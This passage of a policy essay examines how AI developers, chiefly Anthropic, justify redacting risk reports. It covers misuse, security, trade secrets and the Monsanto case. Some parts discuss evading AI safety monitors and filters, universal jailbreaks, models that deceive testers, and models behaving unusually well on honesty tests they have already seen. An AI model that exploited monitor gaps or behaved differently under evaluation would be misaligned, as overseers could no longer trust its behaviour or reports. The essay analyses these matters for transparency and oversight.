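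Two words are limited evidence, since whoever drafted the April note may just have been tidying the sentence. The test of public benefit also still applied to the commercial ground, including the new category. But the public has little information beyond these notes, and a reader would have to compare the documents to notice that the standard had moved. Anthropic keeps a changelog for its policy but not for the wording of its notes.

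The pilot and April notes also leave out two of the policy's four grounds, contracts and personal privacy. Perhaps Anthropic removed nothing on those grounds. If it did remove a partner's name because a contract required it, readers of the notes would have to assume that the name was commercially sensitive, which is a different claim and easier to dispute.

In another respect the notes are stricter, because they commit Anthropic to weighing commercial harm against public benefit. The policy's part on redactions lists intellectual property as a reason to redact and does not mention weighing, although Anthropic does ask external reviewers to judge whether it struck a fair balance. A developer that followed only the list could therefore redact a trade secret of trivial value, as SB 53 also allows.

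### The missing appendix

The first company-wide risk report has the most conspicuous gap. In its contents list, Anthropic labels appendix 7.7 only "[Appendix redacted]", with no title or reason for the removal.

Removing the title is a separate decision from removing the text. A title such as "Security test results" would reveal very little to an attacker, and it would let readers work out which of the report's conclusions might rest on the missing pages. Some titles do reveal the secret, for instance by naming an unannounced project, but the developer can usually substitute a blander one.

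Anthropic seems content with this approach. In July, when it added the duty to disclose redactions, it said in the changelog that its previous risk report already met the new standard. A bracketed entry of this kind therefore presumably counts as disclosure under the policy, though it would be hard to call it even a brief justification.

### Omissions that were never redactions

Anthropic's pilot report also leaves out material that the note on redactions does not cover. To support its claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, Anthropic referred to additional documentation of the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, and to a report on that evidence by its internal Stress-Testing Team. It said it had shared both with METR but was "not including" them in the pilot report. Later it said it had given METR "some further details" about how training might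 have affected the model's written reasoning, but it did not print those either.

The company gave no reason in any of these places. Strictly speaking, it had redacted nothing, because the material had never been part of the report. The distinction makes little difference to a reader trying to judge the argument. The evidence on autonomy supports the first of the report's three main claims. The details about training affect how far anyone can trust the model's written reasoning to show what it is doing, which matters for the second claim.

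Anthropic may have left the documentation on autonomy out of the pilot because it wasn't ready to publish, since the company describes it as "loosely-organized". That would be a reasonable explanation, and a common one in large organisations, but it appears neither in the company's notes nor among the four grounds in its policy. Developers who explain only their redactions never have to disclose that they left out a document because it wasn't ready.

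The same passage contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company admitted there that internal miscommunications about its training practices had become clear only when METR asked questions. A company using "misuse" and "commercial sensitivity" to hide embarrassment could easily have deleted that admission.

In the August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop help with biological weapons had not run on some contractor traffic for eleven months. About 50,000 people had the affected access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The company also acknowledged that senior staff had disagreed about its decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, which came out in a Claude model's review of the report. Few companies would volunteer any of this. These disclosures make a charge of systematic concealment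 harder to sustain, though they do not show whether the incident that Anthropic removed in full was worse than the ones it printed.

### Why a report without marks may still be incomplete

A system card or framework with no redaction marks may be complete, or the developer may have summarised the awkward parts before anyone had to consider redacting them. In a third type, which includes OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the developer says at the start that it won't cover whole subjects, so it doesn't need to mark individual gaps. All three types can look much the same.

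Anthropic's reports have several kinds of gap that no mark in the text would show, and one comes from choosing which incidents to describe. The August report describes failures in the company's safety processes, but thezvi points out that Anthropic calls them only a "representative sample". His favourable view of the report depended partly on the list covering a large share of the failures of similar size, and readers can't tell from the word "sample" whether it does. Anthropic could have partly answered this without describing another incident, by giving the total number of failures it chose from.

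The policy's scope also leaves gaps. A risk report must cover every model that Anthropic has released to the public. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic itself has determined that the model poses risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic can leave out other internal models, and these omissions don't count as redactions.

Similarly, since July a report has needed to be complete only up to a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days for its August report, published on the 14th. The company may add later information but does not guarantee that these additions are complete. As thezvi recounts, staff discovered after the coverage date that they had again trained models on a set of transcripts they had meant to exclude, and the company reported the mistake straight away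 in the August report, although its rules allowed it to wait for the next one.

Vague comparisons can also leave readers without information even when nothing is visibly missing from the text. The August report describes an unreleased Anthropic system, Model 2, as "somewhat more capable" than the company's Mythos 5 model, but says the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi took the choice of comparison as a hint that Model 2 was several releases ahead. A commenter on his post concluded instead that the model was a disappointment and that Anthropic was managing expectations. Anthropic had also published an estimate of Model 2's lead, about 1.5 points on the company's own capability index, but the error bars were wide and thezvi suspected the estimate was too low.

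Anthropic did not know about the most serious gap in its February report, which was that the contractor traffic was running without its filters when the report came out. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has revised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. No redaction policy would have helped, since nobody had removed this information. Even a reader who had the full version in February, including appendix 7.7, would presumably have been misled on this point.

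Readers can find some of these gaps by checking a report against a list of what it must contain. Anthropic's policy has such a list, which includes evaluation results for every model covered, the safeguards in place and noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Anthropic wrote the list itself, which makes it weaker than the uniform indicators that Bommasani and colleagues proposed for the whole industry. One item, "any other considerations material to our risk analysis", doesn't help readers find gaps, because they would already need to know what those considerations were.

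An explicit statement that nothing was removed would be more useful. Jurkovic and colleagues put one, headed "redaction summary statement", at the top of their review of the August report. A developer could similarly state in a system card who had the authority to remove text and whether they used it. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose its redactions, but not to say when it has made none.

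## Withholding to prevent misuse and protect security

A developer that removes text to prevent misuse is predicting what strangers would do with it. The prediction justifies the removal only if four premises hold:

1. The text would help someone cause harm.
2. That person could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. Defenders and the public would gain less from the text than attackers would.
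4. No more general wording would remove the danger and keep the finding.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections against weapons-related misuse that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. At the start, Anthropic explains that the full version contains "information that could enable threat actors", along with proprietary information and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Being unfinished does not make an analysis dangerous to publish. As in its note on the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed its reasons together, without saying which applied to which cut.

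In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic later used footnotes to attribute some individual cuts, in the passages on earlier models and on training environments, to "intellectual property protection", so its stated reason for those cuts was not preventing misuse.

### Who would learn something new

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that a publication helps attackers only if they notice it, understand it, have the equipment and other knowledge to use it, and could not have worked it out alone. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it.

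A developer that cites misuse as a reason for withholding a document should be able to describe the attacker it has in mind. Anthropic, for example, explained that it activated the Opus 4 protections because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model could help people with a basic science or engineering background develop weapons. Such a person might benefit greatly from advice on rescuing a failed experiment but would gain almost nothing from a chart of test scores.

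It is harder to judge what attackers could get elsewhere. Attackers might discover the information themselves or learn it from each other. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore that possibility. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make, since otherwise each group could justify publishing because another was about to. They also reject the excuse that a paper adds little to the existing literature.

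That rule is demanding for a risk report, which may mention facts that have been in textbooks for decades. Repeating such a fact usually adds little danger, unless the developer's choice of fact is itself informative. For example, if a thousand methods have been published, a report that identifies the one that worked in a test saves an attacker a long search.

### The dispute over secrecy in computer security

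Computer security professionals have long argued about whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still accept this principle, and many people in computer security extend it to other systems under the slogan "no security through obscurity". The principle allows secrets only if they are small and easy to replace. But it is a standard for designing systems, and it doesn't settle whether to publish the details of a system that already falls short of it.

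The legal scholar Peter Swire noticed that soldiers believe the opposite. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sets the slogan against the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships, and argues that each is right in different conditions. He sorts the cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
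| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders |

In an earlier draft, Swire gave the example of a military base, which nobody expects to reveal where its booby traps are. But a software developer may have to reveal much about its code before others will trust the code and know how to run it. Secrecy also works best against a first attack. Hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, so its secrets don't last.

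By that reasoning, secrecy should protect the filters on a public AI model only briefly, because anyone with an account can keep trying new requests. It should protect a company's servers for longer, because an intruder may get only one attempt. Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, they don't know each other and no one commands them all. The developer of a model that runs on its own servers can install a fix for everyone at once without telling the public. Its competitors may need to know, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a trick that works against one language model's safeguards often works against others.

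Some evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was more limited. It found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack. But an LSE article on similar evidence adds that attackers also gave up sooner after full disclosure, apparently because defenders had responded faster. The article concludes that disclosure involves a trade-off, which does not by itself justify secrecy.

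In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics replied with other arguments from the same field, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that holding it back was futile.

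Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from computer security transfer easily to AI. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, but much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case they describe, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which few would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

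However, they were writing about research results and deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security. They mention separately that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, which is much of the purpose of a risk report. So a developer can't justify a redaction with their conclusion alone, even if it is right about who would gain the security advantage.

A threat model is a record of what could go wrong with a product and what its designers did about it. Companies usually keep theirs private, and some worry that publishing one would help attackers. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, security engineers Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) reply that if a threat model would help attackers, the product probably has a real flaw that its maker should fix instead of hiding.

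Kohnfelder and Shostack expect companies to redact documents before publishing them. They recommend removing trade secrets, employees' names and links to internal records, then adding context where a removal leaves a gap. They know of no secure product that would need more protection than this. Even banknote makers disclose that they use hidden features to detect forgeries, though they don't describe the features. Kohnfelder and Shostack concede that any disclosure helps attackers slightly, but companies publish manuals and release notes anyway because these help honest people far more.

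Their paper states a position based on experience, and its advice suits flaws that an engineer can repair. AI developers can block the known ways of tricking a model, but they have had much less success in ruling out new ones, so fixing a flaw before publishing may mean waiting indefinitely. The advice to separate the threat from the details is more useful to them. A developer can disclose that some requests get past its filter, and how often, without printing the requests.

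### When general wording is enough

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. For specific vulnerabilities, they want developers to notify everyone who can fix the problem before telling the public. They also argue that industry practices are still immature enough for companies to become more open with little or no loss of security.

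Developers may withhold even general details because several of them can combine into a specific one. American lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory when the government uses it to resist releasing documents. Suppose a developer says in its framework that it monitors only a sample of conversations, in a system card that the monitoring happens overnight, and in a risk report that the monitor performs worst on long conversations. Each statement seems harmless alone, but someone who reads all three learns what kind of conversation to have and roughly how long they have before anyone looks.

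AI has made this kind of assembly much easier. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Few people would search it and everything else the company has published for clues, but a language model can do so quickly. According to The Next Web, a Claude model with access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code took 24 minutes to review part of the report.

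Developers could use the mosaic argument to justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might be harmful when combined with others. A developer that relies on it should be able to show a reader of the full version which published details would become harmful if combined with the removed one. It should also remove as little as possible. In the example, deleting the word "overnight" would prevent the harmful combination and leave readers with both facts they need to judge the monitor.

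Developers also cite danger while leaving out information that would do little to help an attacker. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, made this complaint about a model that Anthropic had not released publicly. Quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she noted that the company had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false alarm rate. She thought that withholding the model served Anthropic's image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another commentator quoted there, Ajder, found the claims substantial. Either way, Anthropic could have published both figures without giving anyone access to the model.

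### Dangerous knowledge in chemical and biological tests

The case for withholding is strongest for the content of chemical and biological tests, because a detailed task with its correct answer may be close to a set of instructions. Publication also helps defenders less than it would in software, because some attacks have no ready defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of viruses that are very hard to vaccinate against. Biosecurity researchers, health agencies and others who could use the details for protection are few enough for a developer to contact privately.

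The case for withholding test results is much weaker. If a developer reports that a model helped untrained people do better on a test, an attacker learns which model to try but not how to make a weapon, and the public learns that the risk is real. Developers can even publish accounts of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among its case studies, and the company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

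A developer that decides alone what counts as hazardous could use that label to withhold an embarrassing result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has rules to prevent this. It withholds material that appears in an existing list, the BioTIER refusal set, or that it judges hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information from its reports, but they have no authority to remove results to conceal a model's performance. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

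### Weaknesses in safeguards

Timing matters most for weaknesses in safeguards, because a method of getting past a filter is much less dangerous once it stops working. The August risk report contains an example of late disclosure. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the biological filters on contractor traffic and the logs that would have recorded it. Anthropic added that before April 2026, someone malicious could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a role testing the safeguards would have been enough.

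Publishing details of the gap in March, while it was still open, would have been reckless. By August Anthropic had closed it, and other developers could use the information. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The company also thought the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about, a warning readers can use only if they know what went wrong.

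It can still be worth withholding details of a repaired weakness if the same attack works on other models or the repair is incomplete. These are reasons only to delay publication, so a developer that gives one should be able to say what must happen before it publishes.

Some weaknesses may never be completely fixed. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on evidence about the "availability and remediation of highly effective universal jailbreaks". A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. The company evidently thought the public could know that such methods existed. For these weaknesses, a developer can publish how common the attacks are and how quickly it responds, while withholding the wording of the attacks.

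Publishing a safeguard carries a different risk, because attackers can practise against it. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news, used a detector to screen out its articles. The detector then had more trouble with the articles that remained, unless the developers retrained it on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. In a report on sabotage by AI models, the attacker might be a model. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a detailed account of what a monitor misses could reach the models it is meant to catch. This supports removing details of how to evade the monitor, but not how often it misses sabotage.

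### The protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so the public has a stake in how well a company guards them. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency about this a clear priority. They say outsiders couldn't tell whether leading developers had adopted practices such as insider-threat detection and access controls.

In its report on activating the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic named its protections without giving their settings, as it had in its 2024 policy. The protections included limits on how much data can leave its systems ("egress bandwidth controls"), rules for changing software, control over what runs on employees' computers, and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. An experienced attacker would already expect most of these, and publishing the list might deter some attackers.

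A developer has a strong reason to withhold the exact settings of its security controls. If it published the rate at which outgoing data triggers an alarm, a thief could copy the weights just slowly enough to avoid it. A thief could also use the names of the people who can authorise access, or details of any system that the controls don't yet cover. The public gains little from any of this information. The developer has a weaker reason to withhold the types of control it uses or the results of an outside audit, unless the audit found a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed.

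### Test questions

Developers and evaluators also withhold test questions that no one could use to cause harm. They worry that a model will train on the questions and then score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Unlike misuse, contamination doesn't require an attacker, and the harm is that the test no longer measures the model's ability accurately.

Contamination can distort a result in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test will look more dangerous than it is. A model that has seen an honesty test may recognise the situation and behave unusually well, which makes it look safer than it is. The second error is worse for the public, so developers have a good reason to withhold tests of behaviour, even those with no hazardous content.

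SecureBio protects its tests from developers as well as from the public. It shares one set of tasks with nobody and compares each model's score on that set with its score on the rest. It also adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help it detect leaked tasks. It doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, and it reports overall scores so that they can't work on particular tasks. The developer may be the most likely source of a leak. According to The Next Web, the Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's August report pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

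This reason applies to the questions and answers in a test that is still in use, but not to the score, the number of questions or how the developer chose them. Publishing a few sample questions also does little damage if the developer stops counting them towards the score. The reason no longer applies once the developer retires the test, although hazardous questions should stay private for other reasons.

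### National security restrictions

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list national security separately from public safety. A developer that cites national security can mean that a law forbids publication or that it thinks publication would benefit a foreign government. These two reasons need different treatment.

If a law forbids publication, the developer must withhold the information whether or not the four premises hold. Nuclear weapon design is the clearest case, because US law restricts the information even when a private company produces it. The developer can usually name the law, or at least confirm that one applies. A lawyer with the full version could check a claim such as "We removed this paragraph because export controls prohibit its publication."

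When the developer relies on its own judgment, the same premises apply, with a government as the attacker. A capable intelligence service can discover many things without help, which weakens the case for hiding them. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because less capable ones may gain more from publication. They also use nuclear research to show that publication can help attackers much more than defenders. Publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries like India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs would not have helped them build bunkers to protect their own.

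Claims that national security requires withholding a document are unusually hard for outsiders to check. External reviewers may lack the clearance to see the text, and even the European AI Office can receive a redacted report if national security laws require it. Developers may also be tempted to use this reason to withhold anything a government would find awkward, especially if that government is a customer. Bommasani and colleagues ask for independent assessment that takes account of the national security risks of disclosure and still gives the public an appropriate view of potential harms. A developer should normally be able to reveal that government specialists tested a model, which broad subject they tested, and whether the result changed its plans, because none of this would show a foreign government how to build anything.

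### One biological test at four levels of detail

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its model helps people with little training plan a hazardous laboratory procedure. It recruits volunteers, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and asks experts to grade their plans. The developer could describe this test at any of four levels of detail.

| Level | What the developer could write | Suitable readers | Reason for any cut |
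|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "The model gives novices meaningful help, so we will keep our strongest safeguards on." | Everyone | None |
| Score | "Novices with the model averaged 62 out of 100. Those without it averaged 41." | Everyone | None |
| Method | "Sixty volunteers had two days each. Four experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. It helped most with [redacted]." | Everyone, except for the redacted words | The words would tell an attacker when to turn to the model |
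| Task content | The instructions, the volunteers' plans and the marking guide | Vetted biosecurity evaluators and government specialists | The material is hazardous, and models that trained on it would spoil the test |

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. A conclusion like this is enough for readers who only want to know what the developer decided, but if it is published without the supporting evidence, readers have to trust the developer's idea of what counts as "meaningful" help.

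A score lets readers see the size of the effect, but they may not know what it measures. In the invented test, a score of 62 might mean a nearly workable plan or one that would fail on the first day. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found this problem in developers' published results. Readers could clearly interpret only the benchmarks (sets of automatically graded questions), because developers or test makers had usually published some sample questions. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, developers published too little to show what a given performance meant.

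When a developer publishes its test methods, outsiders can start to disagree with it. The contents list for the Mythos Preview system card shows that Anthropic described several kinds of biological test, including work by expert testers and trials of how much the model helped people. For a later model, the company gave enough detail for outsiders to criticise one test closely. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined a task in which people and models had to design genetic sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the units of text it processes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had received between two and ten times the model's resources, so the test might have understated what the model could do.

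The reviewers also noticed that only three experts had judged how much the model could help with chemical weapons. None of these facts would help anyone make a weapon, so a developer would have struggled to justify removing them to prevent misuse. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the public evidence, but they couldn't be certain about the possible flaw without more information. They wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the finding and ask follow-up questions.

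Only an assessor who reads the task and the volunteers' plans can tell whether the experts missed a fatal mistake, or whether the instructions accidentally gave away the hardest step. The public can't make that check and shouldn't be able to. The developer can still explain the cut: "We removed the task and the volunteers' answers because they describe a hazardous procedure and because we plan to use the test again. Two outside biosecurity specialists have read them." If the developer later retires the test, it should give only the first reason.

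## Withholding to protect commercial secrets, contracts and privacy

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that redacts a trade secret is protecting itself rather than the public, so it can't justify the redaction by the harm others might do with the information. SB 53 allows such redactions but does not define "trade secret". A court would probably apply California's general definition, which is close to the federal one.

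### How a court would recognise a trade secret

Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. An older definition, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), covers any "formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) suggests that AI companies could claim their system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability might count.

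A trade secret must actually be secret. A company can't claim a method that is generally known in its industry, even if its own staff worked it out independently. It also loses protection if it tells the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it. But a developer can show a full risk report to an external reviewer under a confidentiality agreement and keep its trade secrets, so trade secrecy is a reason to withhold text from the public but a poor reason to withhold it from everyone outside the company.

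A trade secret's value must come from its secrecy, which usually means that a competitor could use the information. Information that is merely embarrassing does not qualify. For example, if a developer finds that its monitor misses a quarter of sabotage attempts, publishing the figure might drive away customers, but no competitor could use it to build a better model. The developer might reply that competitors would quote the figure in their advertising, but by that reasoning every hidden defect in every product would be a trade secret.

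Finally, the owner must have made reasonable efforts to protect the information, for example with access controls and confidentiality agreements. Large developers will usually meet this requirement, but not for a figure that an executive has mentioned in an interview.

Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics, and has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. The next day it published a summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a company must identify its secrets precisely enough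 to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had written that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive.

*Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. xAI may therefore still win with a more specific claim. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The March order is an early ruling on one company's pleadings, but it suggests that a general statement about competition, like those in developers' redaction notes, would not establish a trade secret in court.

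### Sorting the contents of a risk report

Companies can more easily claim trade secret protection for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the details directly. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) makes this point about training data, and it applies to most of what a risk report contains.

| Content | More likely to qualify | Less likely to qualify |
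|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The steps and settings of an unpublished technique | The fact that the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Computing power | How the company divides it among projects | A rough total that outsiders can already estimate |
| Differences between model generations | The change that produced the improvement | The size of the improvement, once customers can test both models |
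| Data filtering | The rule for deciding what to remove | The fact that the developer filters its data, or that a filter failed |
| Internal research results | Which expensive approaches failed, and why | How often a model deceived its testers |
| Incidents | The design of the system involved | What went wrong, and for how long |
| Partners' names | A full list of customers | An evaluator that has published its own report |

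Failed research is the hardest of these to sort, because a failure can be both embarrassing and valuable. If a developer spent four months on a training method that did not reduce deception, a competitor that learned this could avoid the same work. The developer could plausibly redact the method, but would have much less basis for redacting the rate of deception that remained, because a competitor could not learn from the rate which method to avoid.

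Some information is also commercially sensitive only for a time. The capabilities of an unreleased model may be valuable information at first but common knowledge a few months later, after customers have used it. If the model stays inside the company, its capabilities could remain secret, and the public uninformed, for much longer. Some information about computing power is already public too. Any developer that publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it has revealed that it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A more exact figure might still reveal the developer's costs or plans.

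The case for keeping a single partner's name secret is usually weak. A competitor that learned who supplied a developer's bioweapons filter might buy the same filter, but the supplier would probably be willing to sell it one anyway.

### What competitors would gain and what the public would lose

Developers argue that disclosure lets competitors take expensive work for free. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Secrecy also matters more in AI than in many other industries. Lawyers told Law360 that companies rely on trade secret law partly because AI technologies have relatively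 little other intellectual property protection (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

Safety evidence can be expensive to produce. The agricultural company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data at issue in its case against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A competitor could have used those data to get a similar pesticide approved without repeating the tests. AI test results are less useful to competitors in this way, because American developers do not need them for a licence and one model's results cannot substitute for another's. But the test methods may be worth copying.

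Critics reply that one company's loss to a competitor is not a loss to society. If a second developer copies a good technique, the first loses its lead but the technique works just as well. The US Congress reasoned similarly in 1978, when it let pesticide makers rely on each other's data, often for a fee. It expected this to prevent duplicate research and help new firms enter the market.

The developers' best reply is that companies may not pay for research that everyone else can use. Congress responded to this concern by giving companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Monsanto had continued to expand its research after the 1978 changes. This counts against the prediction that disclosure rules stop investment, though the evidence comes from a single company, and nobody knows how much Monsanto would have spent under stricter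 secrecy.

The case for letting other developers copy a method is stronger when the method makes models safer. A new way to catch a model that is sabotaging its developer's research does more good if six companies use it than if only one does. Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it said that it disclosed its August 2026 safeguard failures partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps. But some safety methods also have commercial value. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and became central to commercial chatbots. A developer that published every safety technique would sometimes give competitors techniques that its own products depend on.

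Another argument for withholding risk assessments is that employees who expect the public to read them may write less bluntly, or discuss the worst problems only in conversation. US law accepts a version of this argument for government, and lets agencies withhold many internal drafts and recommendations. That protection generally covers advice and opinions rather than facts, which seems a sensible limit for companies too. A developer could omit an engineer's angry comment about a colleague's test and still publish the result. A wish for candour does not make a passage a trade secret, so under SB 53 a developer would need another ground for removing it from a required document.

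Anthropic's August report disclosed that senior staff disagreed over its risk rating. Employees therefore wrote at least some things frankly despite the prospect of publication, though outsiders cannot know what they chose not to write down.

A company that discloses more than its competitors also puts itself at a disadvantage. It gets the bad headlines and gives away useful details, while a quieter company can read its reports and publish nothing similar. This is a problem with voluntary disclosure, and an argument for requiring every company to disclose. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and it called for mandatory, standardised reports.

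A common disclosure rule keeps competition fair only among the companies that obey it. The 1978 pesticide law prohibited the EPA from giving safety data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A report on a public website can't be restricted this way, because a laboratory in any country can read it. Developers therefore have a stronger case for withholding the working details of a technique than they would if all their competitors were domestic.

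A lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that companies that build AI systems should not also decide what the public learns about them. The institute, which defends free speech, supported California against xAI. Hattingh points out that usually nobody rules on whether information is a trade secret until its owner argues the point in court. Until then, a company can treat any information that is arguably a trade secret as protected.

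Developers can fairly say that they must decide first what to redact, because nobody else knows which details their competitors lack. They also have some reason not to redact too much. The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns clients that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures, and puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. A penalty also deters only if somebody is likely to examine the redaction, and regulators in other industries have procedures for examining redactions.

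The last objection is that a developer that wrongly concludes its model is safe may harm people who never bought it, yet under SB 53 the developer can withhold the evidence from them to protect its commercial interests. In Monsanto's case, a trial court thought the public didn't need safety data because a government agency had already approved each pesticide and its label. The U.S. Supreme Court left the decision about disclosure to Congress, but observed that publication could act as a check on the agency and help people judge their own risks. The trial court's argument is weaker still for AI in the United States, where no agency has to approve a model before its release.

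### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

To sell a pesticide in the United States, companies had to register it and submit supporting test data. In 1972, Congress let them mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets, which the EPA could not disclose. The agency thought this protected little beyond formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued and won rulings that safety data could be trade secrets too, which kept much of the evidence behind the agency's decisions from the public.

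Congress changed the law again in 1978 to let the EPA release health, safety and environmental data to qualified members of the public, even if this revealed trade secrets. Details of manufacturing and quality control stayed private unless the agency decided that disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The trial court agreed and blocked the new rules.

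In June 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. It also held that disclosure destroys this property, because the right to exclude others is what makes a trade secret valuable. Whether the government had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- **Before 22 October 1972:** pesticide law did not promise confidentiality, so disclosure would not be a taking.
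- **From then until 30 September 1978:** the law explicitly promised to protect designated trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From 1 October 1978:** the law warned companies that the agency could disclose safety data, so a company that submitted data anyway had accepted the terms.

The Court added that Monsanto could seek compensation from the government for any taking but could not stop the disclosure. It found nothing unconstitutional in the provisions it reviewed and set aside the trial court's order. The ruling left the law standing, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of it.

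Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought Monsanto had a firm expectation of secrecy because a general criminal law already prohibited officials from disclosing trade secrets without authority. The majority answered that a company in a closely regulated industry of great public concern should have known that the rules might change. In 2002, a federal appeal court took a view closer to O'Connor's. As Hattingh recounts, it invalidated a state law on publishing tobacco ingredients because the legal tradition of letting manufacturers keep ingredients secret was enough to support an expectation of secrecy, even without an explicit promise.

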